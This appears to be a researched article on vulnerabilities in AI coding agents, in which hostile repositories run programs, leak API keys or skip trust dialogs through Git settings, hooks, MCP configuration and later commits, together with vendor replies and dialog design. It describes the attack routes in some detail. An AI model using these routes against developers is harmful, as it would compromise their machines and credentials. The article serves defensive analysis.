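Nizry also found that Claude Code ran two kinds of command from the project's settings before the dialog, the script that fetches credentials for Anthropic's service and a hook. An attacker could deliver these more easily than the Git settings because they came with an ordinary clone. Anthropic had fixed all of these problems by December 16, 2025, in version 2.0.71, by moving the risky steps to after the user's answer. Check Point's report and Sonar's both involve hooks, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the same code was at fault.

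Cursor's command-line agent had a similar flaw in how it set up Git worktrees. A worktree is an extra copy of a repository's files in a separate folder, where the agent can work without touching the files the developer is editing. A new worktree has no compiled files, so by default Cursor ran a setup step first. It took the commands for that step from a file in the repository and passed them straight to a shell before asking about trust.

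Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security, a company that studies attacks on AI agents, reported this on July 20, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Cursor released a build three days later that runs the setup step only after the user grants trust. The setup step also ran outside Cursor's sandbox, even for users who had turned the sandbox on. Manifold says that in current builds the step still runs outside the sandbox once the user grants trust.

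The flaw affected only people who started the agent with the worktree option. Cursor had fixed a very similar flaw in 2025, CVE-2025-64109, in which a different file in the same configuration folder could start an attacker's server when the user opened a project. That earlier flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The worktree feature came out five months after the fix and introduced a new file that could be exploited in a similar way.

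### Settings that send data elsewhere

CVE-2026-21852 could expose a user's API key without starting any program from the project. Claude Code sends the user's requests to a server, and a project's settings file could set the server's address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852*, versions before 2.0.65 read that address and sent requests there, which could include the key, before showing the trust prompt.

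Even if the job applicant declines the trust dialog, the key may already be on the recruiter's server, and it keeps working until the applicant cancels it. A log of the programs that Claude Code started, like the one Nizry used to spot the Git calls, would show nothing odd, because the agent made the request itself.

### Project files that affect whether the dialog appears

In two other flaws, the project could prevent Claude Code from asking the question.

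One vulnerability involved permission modes, which determine how often the agent asks before it acts. OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) explains that Claude Code read the mode from its settings files, including the project's, before it decided whether to show the trust dialog. If the project's settings selected the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code skipped the dialog too. Presumably the reasoning was that anyone who had turned off permission checks had already accepted the risk. That makes sense only when the user chose the mode, and here it was set by whoever wrote the project's settings file.

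MITRE's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) classifies this mistake as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision. Anthropic corrected the order in version 2.1.53.

The other flaw again involved worktrees. A worktree contains a file recording the location of its main repository, and Claude Code used this file to work out which earlier trust decision applied, without checking its contents. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), an attacker who knew or guessed the path of a folder the victim already trusted could point the file at that folder, and Claude Code would then skip the dialog and run the project's hooks. The flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, starting ten version numbers after Anthropic had fixed the problem with permission modes.

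These two flaws are worse for the victim in one respect. When a program runs before the user answers the dialog, the user still sees the dialog and may decide to investigate the project. With these flaws, no dialog appears, so the session looks exactly like one in a folder the user approved months ago.

### GitSpawn

On September 1, 2026, Rosales published eight findings in seven coding agents under the name GitSpawn. In each, the agent causes Git to run a program named in the repository's own Git configuration. Most use core.fsmonitor, the setting Steven wrote about in 2022. The agent's own code calls Git, so the permission prompts and sandbox that apply to the model's commands don't apply to that call.

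As in Steven's basic attack, the repository must arrive with its .git folder intact, and Rosales used a zip file in every demonstration. This makes GitSpawn harder to deliver than the hooks and setup files described above, but an attacker posing as a recruiter can easily send an archive instead of a link.

Heaton reports that in Claude Code and an agent called Hermes, the attacker's program ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt. In Alibaba's Qwen Code it ran before the user had signed in, and in xAI's Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke.

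The table combines the accounts by grith and paddo of what Manifold reported and what had happened by September 1.

| Agent | Date of report | Vendor's response | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | June 26 | Duplicate of another report from the same day | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | July 15 | Duplicate of an internal ticket | Unpatched in 2.1.252 |
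| Codex | Not given | Three CVEs | Fixed in 0.131.0 of the command-line version |
| Cursor | Not given | Duplicate | Fixed, with no advisory |
| Goose | July 13 | Acknowledgement and a CVE | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | July 14 | Duplicate of a report that xAI had closed as informative | Unpatched in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes | July 20 | None, after six attempts at contact | Unpatched in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | July 7 | Acceptance by Alibaba's security team | Unpatched in 0.22.3 |

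The first row describes a setback for Anthropic, which had dealt with the same Git setting in Claude Code the year before. The second concerns a command that sends code to a paid cloud review service. Manifold found that the command's use of Git left another dangerous setting in force, but has not said publicly which one.

Some evidence suggests that later versions of Claude Code are hardened against this. paddo set up a harmless test of core.fsmonitor in a folder he had never trusted, and Claude Code 2.1.259 did not trigger it. He used non-interactive mode, though, which shows no trust dialog, so the test is weaker evidence about an ordinary start. grith searched the program files of versions 2.1.263, 2.1.265 and 2.1.266 and found text that clears core.fsmonitor, turns off Git's hooks and makes Git refuse hidden bare repositories.

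grith concludes that Claude Code now does this on every Git call. The evidence doesn't go that far. Finding the text in a program shows that some part of it can use these protections, and the trouble with the cloud review was precisely that one part did not. Nor would clearing core.fsmonitor close a path that relies on a different setting.

### OpenAI's three CVEs

OpenAI published three CVEs on the same day as GitSpawn, each for a different group of Git settings. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) reproduces the company's description of the core.fsmonitor flaw. Both the Codex command-line tool and the desktop app collected information about the repository without disabling core.fsmonitor. OpenAI advised anyone who couldn't update to avoid opening archives or copied folders that might contain an attacker's Git configuration.

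OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590* covers a flaw, found only in the desktop app, involving the setting that tells Git where to find its hooks. The remaining flaw, also in the desktop app, involved filters, which are programs that convert files as Git stores them. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19593* quotes OpenAI's statement that the program ran "without a workspace-trust prompt, command approval, or interaction with a model", so the victim only had to open the folder.

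At least one of the three traces to an earlier report by someone else, although paddo lists them all as OpenAI's response to Manifold. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) credits Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs with finding the filter flaw. He found it for Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into current products for prizes. OpenAI received the report on June 2, more than three weeks before Manifold's first report to any vendor, so several people were evidently looking for similar flaws at the same time.

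Zero Day Initiative calls the filter flaw remote code execution, a phrase that usually suggests an attacker can break in over a network. paddo rejects that label for GitSpawn because the victim has to receive a folder and open it. OpenAI also classifies the attack as local in its severity rating for the core.fsmonitor flaw. The attacker can be far from the victim in either case, so the disagreement is mostly about wording, but "remote" makes the flaw sound easier to exploit than it is.

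Nobody seems to have used these flaws in a real attack. As of December 1, 2026, OffSeq knew of no reports of the hooks flaw being exploited, and OpenCVE listed the core.fsmonitor flaw's chance of exploitation as below 1%. A victim would have little to notice, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened, but it is consistent with how awkward such an attack is to deliver.

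### Duplicate and informative reports

By paddo's count, vendors closed five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates. Four are identifiable from the individual outcomes he lists, and by elimination the fifth was probably the Codex report. He infers that other researchers had found the same flaws, but at least one of the earlier records was Anthropic's own internal ticket. The company therefore knew of the cloud review flaw by mid-July and hadn't fixed it by September.

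grith is harsher, and describes a duplicate as a report that someone read, matched to a known problem and then didn't fix. Its own table contradicts this. Anthropic closed the June report as a duplicate and, by grith's reckoning, had a patch out within three days. Cursor also fixed the flaw in its duplicate report. The label tells an outsider very little about whether a repair is coming.

When a vendor closes a report as informative, it means the vendor thinks the report describes no security problem. Cursor closed the report on the worktree flaw this way six days after releasing the fix. It gave Manifold two reasons: the user has to clone or open a repository that the attacker controls, and the report did not demonstrate a bypass of workspace trust.

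Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. It also pointed out that exploiting CVE-2025-64109 had required the same user action, and Cursor had treated that as a serious vulnerability.

Manifold's argument is stronger. Trust dialogs exist for people who open repositories that an attacker may control, so the first reason would excuse nearly every trust dialog failure. The second reason might hold if "bypass" means defeating a prompt that has already appeared, but Cursor fixed the problem by moving the command behind the trust prompt, which makes it hard to argue that trust wasn't involved. Cursor's decision also departs from the general practice Plaskett described, in which vendors accept responsibility for code that runs before the user agrees.

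xAI had closed an earlier report of the Grok Build flaw as informative, and then closed Manifold's as a duplicate of it. So a decision that something was no security problem also disposed of the next person's attempt to report it. paddo compares this with Anthropic's reply to the researcher Johann Rehberger, who had broken Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic called that mode a convenience feature and not a security boundary. The comparison is a loose one. Auto mode reviews what the model does in a session the user has chosen to start, and a user can reasonably expect it to miss things. Few people would expect an agent to run a stranger's program because they pressed a key.

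The label matters to users because a vendor that sees no security problem has no reason to publish an advisory. Cursor published none for the worktree flaw, and its July changelog doesn't list the build with the fix. Manifold argues that people on older versions learn from advisories that they need to update. Anthropic publishes CVEs for many of its trust flaws, but paddo read the changelog for version 2.1.196 and every later version and found no mention of Git or the trust dialog. Most affected Claude Code users should get the fix through automatic updates, but developers whose company keeps them on a specific version won't.

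### Waiting for the answer, or removing the dangerous settings

Vendors have fixed these flaws in two ways. One is to wait until the user accepts before the agent calls Git or loads the project's settings. VS Code did this for Git in 2021, and Nizry recommends it. The other is to make the early call but disable the settings that could start a program, for example by telling Git to ignore core.fsmonitor.

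paddo presents Anthropic as having chosen removal over gating. In fact it has used both. Version 2.0.34 gated "git status", and Claude Code waits for trust before it asks Git whether a local settings file belongs to the repository. But the June fix, on paddo's reading of Manifold's post, removed settings from individual calls.

The table compares how far each repair would go against the flaws in this section.

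| Flaw | Waiting for the answer | Removing dangerous settings |
|---|---|---|
| Git calls at startup | Stops them | Stops the settings that the developers thought of, in the calls they changed |
| Yarn plugins | Stops them | Needs separate work for Yarn |
| Hooks and Cursor's worktree setup | Stops them | Little use, since the whole purpose of the file is to supply a command |
| Redirected requests | Stops them if network requests also wait | Works if the agent ignores the project's address |
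| Project chooses the permission mode | Does not help if the project can switch off the question | Works if the agent ignores the project's choice |
| False pointer to a trusted folder | Does not help unless the agent checks the pointer | Works only by checking or ignoring the pointer |

Removal has to cover every dangerous setting in every early call. Claude Code 2.0.50 ran five Git commands before the dialog. If Git had only ten settings that could start a program, someone would have to check fifty combinations, and a sixth command would add ten more. Most would be harmless, like the pager that Git never started, but a later change to a command can change which ones are.

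A new feature that uses Git can reintroduce the problem even if earlier fixes stay in place, and such features are common in coding agents. According to paddo, Anthropic added the cloud review command in version 2.1.111, after the repairs that followed Sonar's study. The command called Git without all the protection it needed, and the flaw was still there more than a hundred version numbers later.

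If every feature called Git through one shared function, the settings could be removed in one place, and new features that used it would be protected too. The developers would still need a complete list of the settings. OpenAI's three CVEs covered three different mechanisms, and the one involving filters is especially hard to handle because whoever configures a Git filter chooses its name, so there is no single setting to clear.

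Removing settings from Git also works only if the program the agent starts is really Git. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that Cursor's editor could run a program supplied by the project instead. Mindgard had told Cursor about this in December 2025, and there was still no patch when Mindgard published the details seven months later. Waiting for the user's answer to the trust dialog would also prevent this, but Cursor's editor doesn't show the dialog by default.

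Gating is also easier to test than removal, which requires the developer to know what to look for. To test gating, a developer can start the agent in an unfamiliar folder, leave the dialog unanswered, and log every program the agent starts and every address it contacts. Anything in the log that depends on the project needs an explanation. Nizry found the Git calls in much this way, without knowing in advance which settings were dangerous.

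How much users lose to gating depends on what the tool can do without trust. In VS Code, someone who only wants to read a project can't see its Git history in the editor, possibly for as long as they keep the folder open. Zed doesn't start the project's language servers, so the reader may not have error checking or code completion, though servers that Zed has installed for all projects still start. When the user withdraws trust from every project, Zed restarts itself so that no server or setting from an untrusted project stays active.

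Waiting to run Git until the user accepts would affect Claude Code much less, because it does little in an untrusted folder and hardly needs the current branch name before then. Running Git afterwards might briefly delay the first prompt. The wait would affect Codex and Gemini CLI more because both can keep working in an untrusted project, where knowing which files have changed would help the model. They have to either do without that information or call Git with the dangerous settings removed.

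A tool also can't always wait for the user to answer the dialog before reading project files. Claude Code has to read a project's allow rules to list them in the dialog, which is safe as long as it treats them only as text to display. It also ties trust to a repository, so it has to identify the folder's repository before it can look up the user's earlier decision. CVE-2026-40068 is a vulnerability in that step. VS Code records trust by folder path, so it can look up the decision without reading anything inside the project.

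Waiting for the user's answer works best for anything that can start a program or send data, because it also covers settings that nobody has yet identified as dangerous. An agent must read a few things before the answer, such as the location of the main repository, and these need their own checks. Removing settings is a useful second layer for tools that keep working without trust, and for headless runs, where there is no answer to wait for.

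## Whether accepting the trust dialog is informed consent

Vendors generally fix code that runs before the user answers the trust dialog. When code runs afterwards, they tend to reply that the user agreed to it. Anthropic gave Adversa AI this reply in 2026, and a VS Code developer said much the same after attackers used his editor against job applicants. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

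1. The tool asked the user.
2. The question conveyed what would follow.
3. The user could have refused.
4. The user was able to judge the project.
5. Therefore the user authorised whatever the project ran after they accepted.

"Authorised" can mean that the user accepted the dialog, or that they knowingly agreed to run a stranger's program. Vendors need a rule for sorting bug reports, and the first meaning gives them a clear one, under which they count only code that runs before the user answers the dialog. That rule depends only on the first premise, whereas showing that a developer knowingly agreed requires all four.

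The first premise holds for ordinary interactive sessions in most agents. It fails in Cursor's editor and Gemini CLI, which show no dialog by default, and on build servers, where there is nobody to ask. The other three premises are harder to assess, even for a developer who saw the dialog and pressed Enter.

### TrustFall

Adversa AI published TrustFall on May 7, 2026. Adversa researcher Rony Utevsky built a project with two small configuration files, one that defined a local MCP server and one that approved the server in advance. When Utevsky opened the project in Claude Code 2.1.129 and accepted the trust dialog, the server started immediately, before the model had done anything. It ran with the developer's full rights and no further prompt. In the harmless version that Adversa released, the server opens the calculator.

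Adversa reported this to Anthropic, which declined it. Utevsky then tried the same approach on Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI, and it worked on all three. All four agents preselected the accepting answer, so pressing Enter once was enough. Adversa concluded that the vendors shared a convention and that it no longer made sense to report it to each of them as a separate bug, so Anthropic's is the only vendor reply in the report.

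According to Adversa, Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, so accepting it means consenting to everything in that configuration, including the MCP servers. Anthropic contrasted this with CVE-2025-59536, in which code ran before the dialog and so crossed the boundary. Help Net Security asked Anthropic for its own account but had no answer when it published *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, so this description of Anthropic's position comes from Adversa, the other party to the dispute.

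Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there. It objects to the second premise, arguing that users can't tell from the dialog what they are accepting.

### What the dialogs disclose

The four agents behaved alike in Adversa's test, but their dialogs gave users different amounts of information.

| Agent, May 2026 | Mentions MCP servers | Names each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
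| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Yes | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |

Claude Code's trust dialog disclosed more before version 2.1. It warned that the project's MCP file could execute code, and it offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder with MCP servers disabled, or refuse. Version 2.1 replaced this with the question "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a note below it that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

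Adversa objects to the word "here", because an MCP server can read the user's whole account, including keys and other projects. The objection is fair, although an experienced developer would know that a running program isn't confined to its folder. Making Claude Code the subject of the sentence is arguably more misleading. Someone who knows that the agent normally asks before running a command could accept the dialog expecting to be asked. In TrustFall, the agent started the project's own program without asking.

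The dialog that Adversa tested listed nothing, but Anthropic's current documentation describes one that lists the project's allow rules and any extra folders the project would make accessible. Listing the allow rules covers another route in the TrustFall report, in which a project uses such a rule to approve a tool in advance and the model later calls it.

How much has changed for MCP servers is less clear. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that Claude Code asks for approval in interactive sessions before it uses a project's servers, and that a cloned repository can't approve its own servers while the folder is untrusted. This probably means that the repository's approval does count once the user accepts the trust dialog. If so, the separate approval prompt still wouldn't appear for a project like Utevsky's.

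### A stronger warning for a different setting

Adversa also compared the MCP approvals with the permission mode that skips permission checks. In the version it tested, when a project requested that mode, Claude Code showed a second dialog in red text with "No, exit" preselected. Claude Code showed no second dialog when a project approved its own MCP servers.

Adversa considers the setting that allows MCP servers more dangerous than the one that skips permission checks, though only the latter has an extra defence. Skipping permission checks lets the model use its own tools freely, but an attacker still has to get the model to do something harmful. An MCP server is a program the attacker chooses, and its code runs as soon as the server starts. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that an extra defence on one doesn't mean the other lacks a boundary.

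Adversa is right that a shared MCP server is more dangerous than a model without permission checks when the project is hostile. In an honest project the reverse is probably true, because a shared server is routine, while a model without permission checks can do damage through an ordinary mistake or a malicious web page. Kapner and colleagues found MCP configuration in 1,063 of the 2,660 agent setups they scanned, about 40%, so users would soon get used to a red warning for each one. None of this supports the second premise, because the user learned about one setting and not about the other.

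Some of Adversa's supporting comparisons are weaker. It says the "autoMode" setting approves the agent's built-in tools, and cites Claude Code's refusal to accept that setting from a project as evidence of inconsistency. Anthropic's documentation described the setting in June as a way to customise what the auto mode classifier blocks and allows. Adversa also lists the location of the agent's memory folder as a setting that projects can't control, but the same documentation says Claude Code accepts it from a project once the user trusts the project folder.

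Even so, the contrast has become sharper since May. Projects can no longer select the mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic says in its current settings reference that Claude Code even ignores a project's labels for the model menu, "so a repository you clone can't relabel the picker". A misleading label there could do far less harm than a program that runs unannounced.

### The argument over VS Code's wording

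VS Code's dialog drew similar criticism in the argument over Jamf's January 2026 report on fake recruiters. Imms, of the VS Code team, defended it, saying that users see a large, strongly worded dialog before anything in the folder can run, according to Visual Studio Magazine. He argued that at some point it is up to users not to dismiss the dialog by declaring trust they don't have.

Several users replied that they hadn't understood it. One had used the editor for years and still couldn't say exactly what Restricted Mode was. Another said that the warning that VS Code "may automatically execute files" read like boilerplate. Someone else had not realised that trusting a folder could start a program before they did anything else, such as run the tests.

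Imms defended "may" as the most accurate word. Whether anything runs depends on the user's extensions as well as the project, and the core editor can't determine what each extension will do. The team had considered giving more detail but decided it would be too much for users to take in at that moment. After the exchange, he opened an issue about revising the dialog's wording.

His defence works for extensions but less well for tasks. VS Code reads the tasks file itself and could tell the user that it contains a command set to run when the folder opens. A coding agent could likewise tell the user what command starts an MCP server, since it has to know the command to run it. Gemini CLI at least names the server beforehand.

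Imms had a stronger case that people had been warned, since anyone who read the first sentence of the dialog knew that code might run. But they had no way to tell the folders where code would run from the many where it wouldn't. VS Code now opens new folders in Restricted Mode without the dialog, so people can at least look at the files first.

### What refusing costs

Whether the third premise holds depends heavily on the tool. In VS Code, a person who refuses can still read and edit the project. In Claude Code, refusing mostly means not using the agent in that project. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes a maintainer who approves the dialog for their own repository because they can't use the tool otherwise, and calls this a choice with "no middle ground". The older dialog had offered a middle ground by letting users trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off.

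Other agents still let people decline and carry on working. Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, then ignores the project's configuration, keeps the user's own, and asks again next time. Codex works in much the same way. This suits the job applicant, who wants help with the code in the exercise and has no interest in the recruiter's settings.

Theia IDE disables all its AI features in an untrusted project but leaves them visible. The chat box shows a message that the features are restricted and a button that opens the trust dialog. The button helps people who are ready to trust the project, but it also makes granting trust the quickest way to get the features back.

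A well-prepared Claude Code user can refuse some of a project's configuration. Anthropic documents command-line options that exclude a project's settings or its MCP servers for a session. Adversa recommends that individual developers install the kind of policy file that companies use, because its settings override the project's. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that the company hadn't often seen secure policies of this kind in use. The dialog doesn't offer any of these options, and a person who first learns about the risk from the dialog is unlikely to know that they exist.

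### Whether users can judge a project

Vendors leave the judgement to users because users usually know where a project came from. The fake interviews, part of a campaign researchers call Contagious Interview, deceive users about this. Microsoft says the campaign has been active since at least December 2022 and that the attackers' fake recruitment processes closely resemble real technical interviews. The campaign's recent targets included developers at business software providers and at media and communications companies.

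*Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026), written for the security company Jamf, describes the campaign's move to VS Code projects and notes that researchers attribute the campaign to a group working for North Korea. When victims cloned a repository from GitHub or GitLab, opened it in VS Code and trusted its authors, the editor processed the project's tasks file. On a Mac, according to Visual Studio Magazine's summary, the task ran a hidden shell command that downloaded JavaScript and passed it directly to Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The malware could keep running after the victim closed VS Code.

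If these applicants confirmed in VS Code's trust dialog that they trusted the authors, they were probably being honest, because they thought the authors were a prospective employer. A clearer description of what trust allows might have made some of them more careful, but it wouldn't have revealed that the company was fake.

Reading the code doesn't reliably help either. OpenSourceMalware's *DPRK Contagious Interview “Fake Font” Abuses VS Code Tasks* identified 17 repositories and 11 variants of an attack that disguised malware as web fonts. Fonts are a normal part of a web project, so an applicant who glanced through the folder would have had little reason to open them. The security company Elastic found that some people who had run the test projects reported suspicious behaviour, while others worked on the files and uploaded them to GitHub without noticing the malicious code.

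A project can be dangerous even when the user is right about its source. VPN Central's *Void Dokkaebi uses fake job interviews to spread malware through code repositories* reports that by late March 2026 the security company Trend Micro had counted more than 750 infected repositories and over 500 malicious VS Code task configurations. Some of the repositories with signs of infection had ties to established organisations such as DataStax, a database company. Trend Micro also found 101 copies of a tool for tampering with commits, so a normal-looking project history is also weak evidence of safety.

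These reports are a biased sample because they describe attacks that researchers found, often because the attacks had worked. Nobody knows how many applicants saw the dialog, became suspicious and closed the window. The fourth premise may hold for many users, but it is weakest for those an attacker has deliberately deceived.

### Measured responses to warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, 2013), the best-known field study of browser warnings, found that some people do pay attention to security warnings, although it is sometimes claimed that nobody does. The study analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users and measured how often people clicked through to the site anyway.

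| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33% | 70% |

Most people heeded malware and phishing warnings. These appear only when a site is on a list of suspected attackers, so the warning is evidence that something is wrong. Certificate warnings often result from mistakes on legitimate sites, and people ignored them more often. The large gap between the two browsers suggests that design matters, though the browsers differed in several ways. For example, Firefox could remember an exception, so its users didn't have to dismiss the same warning repeatedly.

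A trust dialog that appears for every new folder is even less like the malware warning, because whether a folder is new has almost nothing to do with whether it is malicious. Akhawe and Felt's results therefore don't show that people would heed the dialog.

Repetition makes people less attentive to security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at such warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It declined less when the warning's appearance changed. The study measured attention in a scanner, not decisions at work, but it suggests that habituation starts early and is involuntary.

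People are also more likely to accept a consent request that looks familiar. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell varied a dialog shown to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more it resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted. A trust dialog is another box that developers have to answer before using the program they wanted to open, and the accept option is often already selected.

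When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure covers individual actions, and no comparable number for trust dialogs seems to be public. It doesn't prove that users were careless, since about 93% of the proposed actions may have been fine. But Anthropic does treat "prompt fatigue" as a problem in its security documentation, and now has a classifier answer most of these prompts by default. Users must still judge the trust dialog themselves, although the rest of the design tries to demand less of their attention.

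### Why accepting is usually right

A calculation with invented numbers shows why careful people also learn to click yes. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 new projects is hostile and that the dialog appears for all of them. A developer who opens five new projects a week would meet a hostile one about once every four years.

Now suppose that a better tool shows the dialog only when it finds something risky. It does so for 90% of hostile projects and 20% of harmless ones. The chance that a project is hostile, given that the dialog appeared, is:

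(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0045, or 0.45%

The table applies the same numbers to 100,000 new projects.

| | Dialog for every project | Dialog for risky-looking projects |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogs shown | 100,000 | 20,070 |
| Dialogs for hostile projects | 100 | 90 |
| Chance that a dialog means a hostile project | 0.1% | About 0.45% |
| Hostile projects with no dialog | 0 | 10 |

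The detector in this example is fairly good, but about 222 of every 223 dialogs are false alarms. The tool shows a dialog for 90% of hostile projects and 20% of harmless ones, and harmless projects are far more common. For half of the dialogs to concern hostile projects, the tool could show one for only about 0.09% of harmless projects.

The 20% is invented but not far-fetched, given that Kapner and colleagues' scan flagged 15.4% of ordinary agent setups.

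Showing fewer dialogs is still useful because the developer in the example sees about 80% fewer and has less opportunity to become habituated to them. But the harm from the ten hostile projects that the detector misses depends on what the tool does when it shows no dialog. If it treats them as trusted, their code runs without the developer being asked. A missed detection does much less harm if the tool leaves the project's configuration switched off.

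### What a list of programs would add

If a trust dialog gave a complete, readable list of the programs that would start when the user accepted, it would largely repair the second premise. It would help less with the fourth, because many harmless projects also start programs, so an entry on the list is weak evidence that a project is hostile.

The list helps because users can compare it with what they expect from the project. A regular contributor may expect a database server to start. A job applicant opening a small programming exercise has no reason to expect any program to start before they have typed a request, and might stop to ask why one would. The same list can therefore reassure one person and alarm another, and a detector that looks only at the files can't reproduce that difference.

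If a trust dialog lists what a project will run, it has to show the commands for the user's consent to be informed. Gemini CLI names the MCP servers, but the project's author chooses those names, and Adversa's example used the name of an ordinary code-checking tool. A command is harder to disguise, although it may only point to a script that the user would have to open. The server's definition can also contain the whole program, leaving no separate script for a reviewer or scanner to find. Vibe's dialog lists the files it detected but doesn't analyse them, so Mistral tells users to review the files themselves.

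An incomplete list can also be misleading. In Datadog Security Labs' test of Claude Code, the project changed where the agent looked for Git, so a list of hooks and MCP servers would have been empty. An agent can list the programs that a project names directly, but not everything that a changed environment might cause later programs to run, and the dialog would have to make that limit clear.

Adversa proposes a separate dialog for MCP servers, with refusal preselected and approval for each server. Preselecting refusal would stop people from accepting by pressing Enter out of habit. It wouldn't help them tell a good server from a bad one, and if the dialog appeared for 40% of agent setups, many would get used to pressing the extra key. Approval for each server would help more, because users could allow the one they recognise and leave the others off. It would also restore some of the choice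 that Claude Code's dialog lost.

Anthropic already applies a stricter standard elsewhere in Claude Code. According to its changelog, Anthropic changed the list of recently blocked actions on October 30, 2026, so that users can approve an action only if they can read it in full, even if the terminal window is simply too short to show it. If the trust dialog followed the same rule, users couldn't trust a project until they could read every command it was about to start.

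## Whether trust should survive changes to the project

Even if a trust dialog showed every command in full and the user read them all, their decision would only cover the project as it was that day. Projects change often, and most editors and agents keep applying the original decision to the changed files.

Under path trust, the tool checks only whether the folder's location is on its list. If a developer deletes a trusted folder and clones an unrelated project to the same place, VS Code treats the new project as trusted.

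Under content trust, the tool also compares a fingerprint of the files, like the hash that direnv stores. Call the contents the user approved c₀, the contents now c, and the function that computes the fingerprint h. The tool then starts the project's programs only if

h(c) = h(c₀)

The hard part is deciding which files belong in c.

### One line changed in March

In January, a developer joins a project and opens it in a coding agent. The project defines one local MCP server, which lets the agent query a test database. The developer reads the definition, finds nothing wrong with it, and accepts the trust dialog.

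In March, someone steals a colleague's GitHub access token. They change one line of the server's definition so that the same server name starts a different program, then push the change to the shared repository. The next morning, the developer pulls the latest changes and starts the agent. Because the folder is on the agent's list of trusted locations, the agent starts the server without showing a dialog, and the attacker's program runs with the developer's rights.

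Programmers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. A program checks something, uses it later, and misses a change made in between. In textbook cases, the attacker has a fraction of a second to make that change. Here the check was the developer's answer to the trust prompt in January, so the attacker can make the change at any time while the developer keeps the folder.

### What Mindgard reported, and how the vendors replied

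Mindgard reported this behaviour to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within two weeks in February 2026. In Claude Code, its researchers changed the command behind an MCP server that the user had already approved, and the next session ran the new command without a prompt. They found nine other routes through files that Git tracks. Some ran commands, while others leaked data or gave the model new instructions.

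Codex also loaded a changed server definition without asking. Mindgard listed other Codex settings that a later commit could change, including the sandbox mode, the approval policy and the notification command. That list may be out of date, since according to OpenAI's current documentation, Codex ignores some project settings, including the notification command, even in a trusted project. Gemini CLI gave the best initial warning, because its dialog names the project's MCP servers, but it too loaded later changes silently.

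None of the vendors disputed the behaviour. Anthropic closed the report as informative, OpenAI closed it as informational, and Google closed it as intended behaviour that it wouldn't fix. By Mindgard's account, Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace includes trusting whatever the repository later contains, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review. OpenAI's reviewer said the user had already trusted the repository and that asking again could cause approval fatigue, especially if several tools asked about the same change. Google's reply amounted to saying that trust applies to the folder.

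Mindgard objects that nobody reading the dialog would guess that their consent covers commits by people who haven't joined the project yet. The vendors could add a sentence saying so, which would make the consent better informed but wouldn't help the developer in March.

Code review is a weak safeguard here. Mindgard points out that a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a pull request with forty files, particularly if they don't know that the setting starts a program. An attacker who has stolen a colleague's write access may also be able to skip review unless the repository requires it.

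The vendors have a better argument than any that Mindgard attributes to them. An attacker who can change the MCP configuration can usually also change the tests, which the developer is about to run. Asking the developer to approve the new configuration would then only move the attack to another file. How much asking would still help depends on the agent. In Cursor or Codex, the tests may run inside a sandbox while hooks typically run outside it, so forcing the attacker to use the tests would limit the damage. Asking helps less in Claude Code with its default settings, where an approved test command has the user's full rights. It helps more when a colleague fetches the project only to read it.

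### Cursor's fix and VS Code's reversal

Cursor had received a very similar report seven months earlier and treated it as a vulnerability. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of Check Point describe the flaw, which the company named MCPoison. Cursor asked the user to approve each new MCP server but tied that approval only to the server's name. An attacker could get a harmless command approved and later replace it with a different one under the same name. Cursor then ran the new command every time the user opened the project.

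Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor fixed it thirteen days later in version 1.3. After that, any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Mindgard praises Cursor for putting the fix on its public changelog, but Charikov and colleagues say that the release notes didn't mention the vulnerability and that their own tests confirmed the fix.

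Mindgard considers its own findings the same bug as Cursor's, but they differ in what the user had approved. Cursor's users had approved a particular server, so running another command under that server's name clearly went beyond the approval. Approval of a whole folder is vaguer, and a vendor can argue that it covers whatever the folder later contains. That defence is reasonable for hooks in Claude Code, which never had a separate approval. It is much less convincing for Mindgard's main example, where the user had approved the server and the new command inherited the approval because the name hadn't changed.

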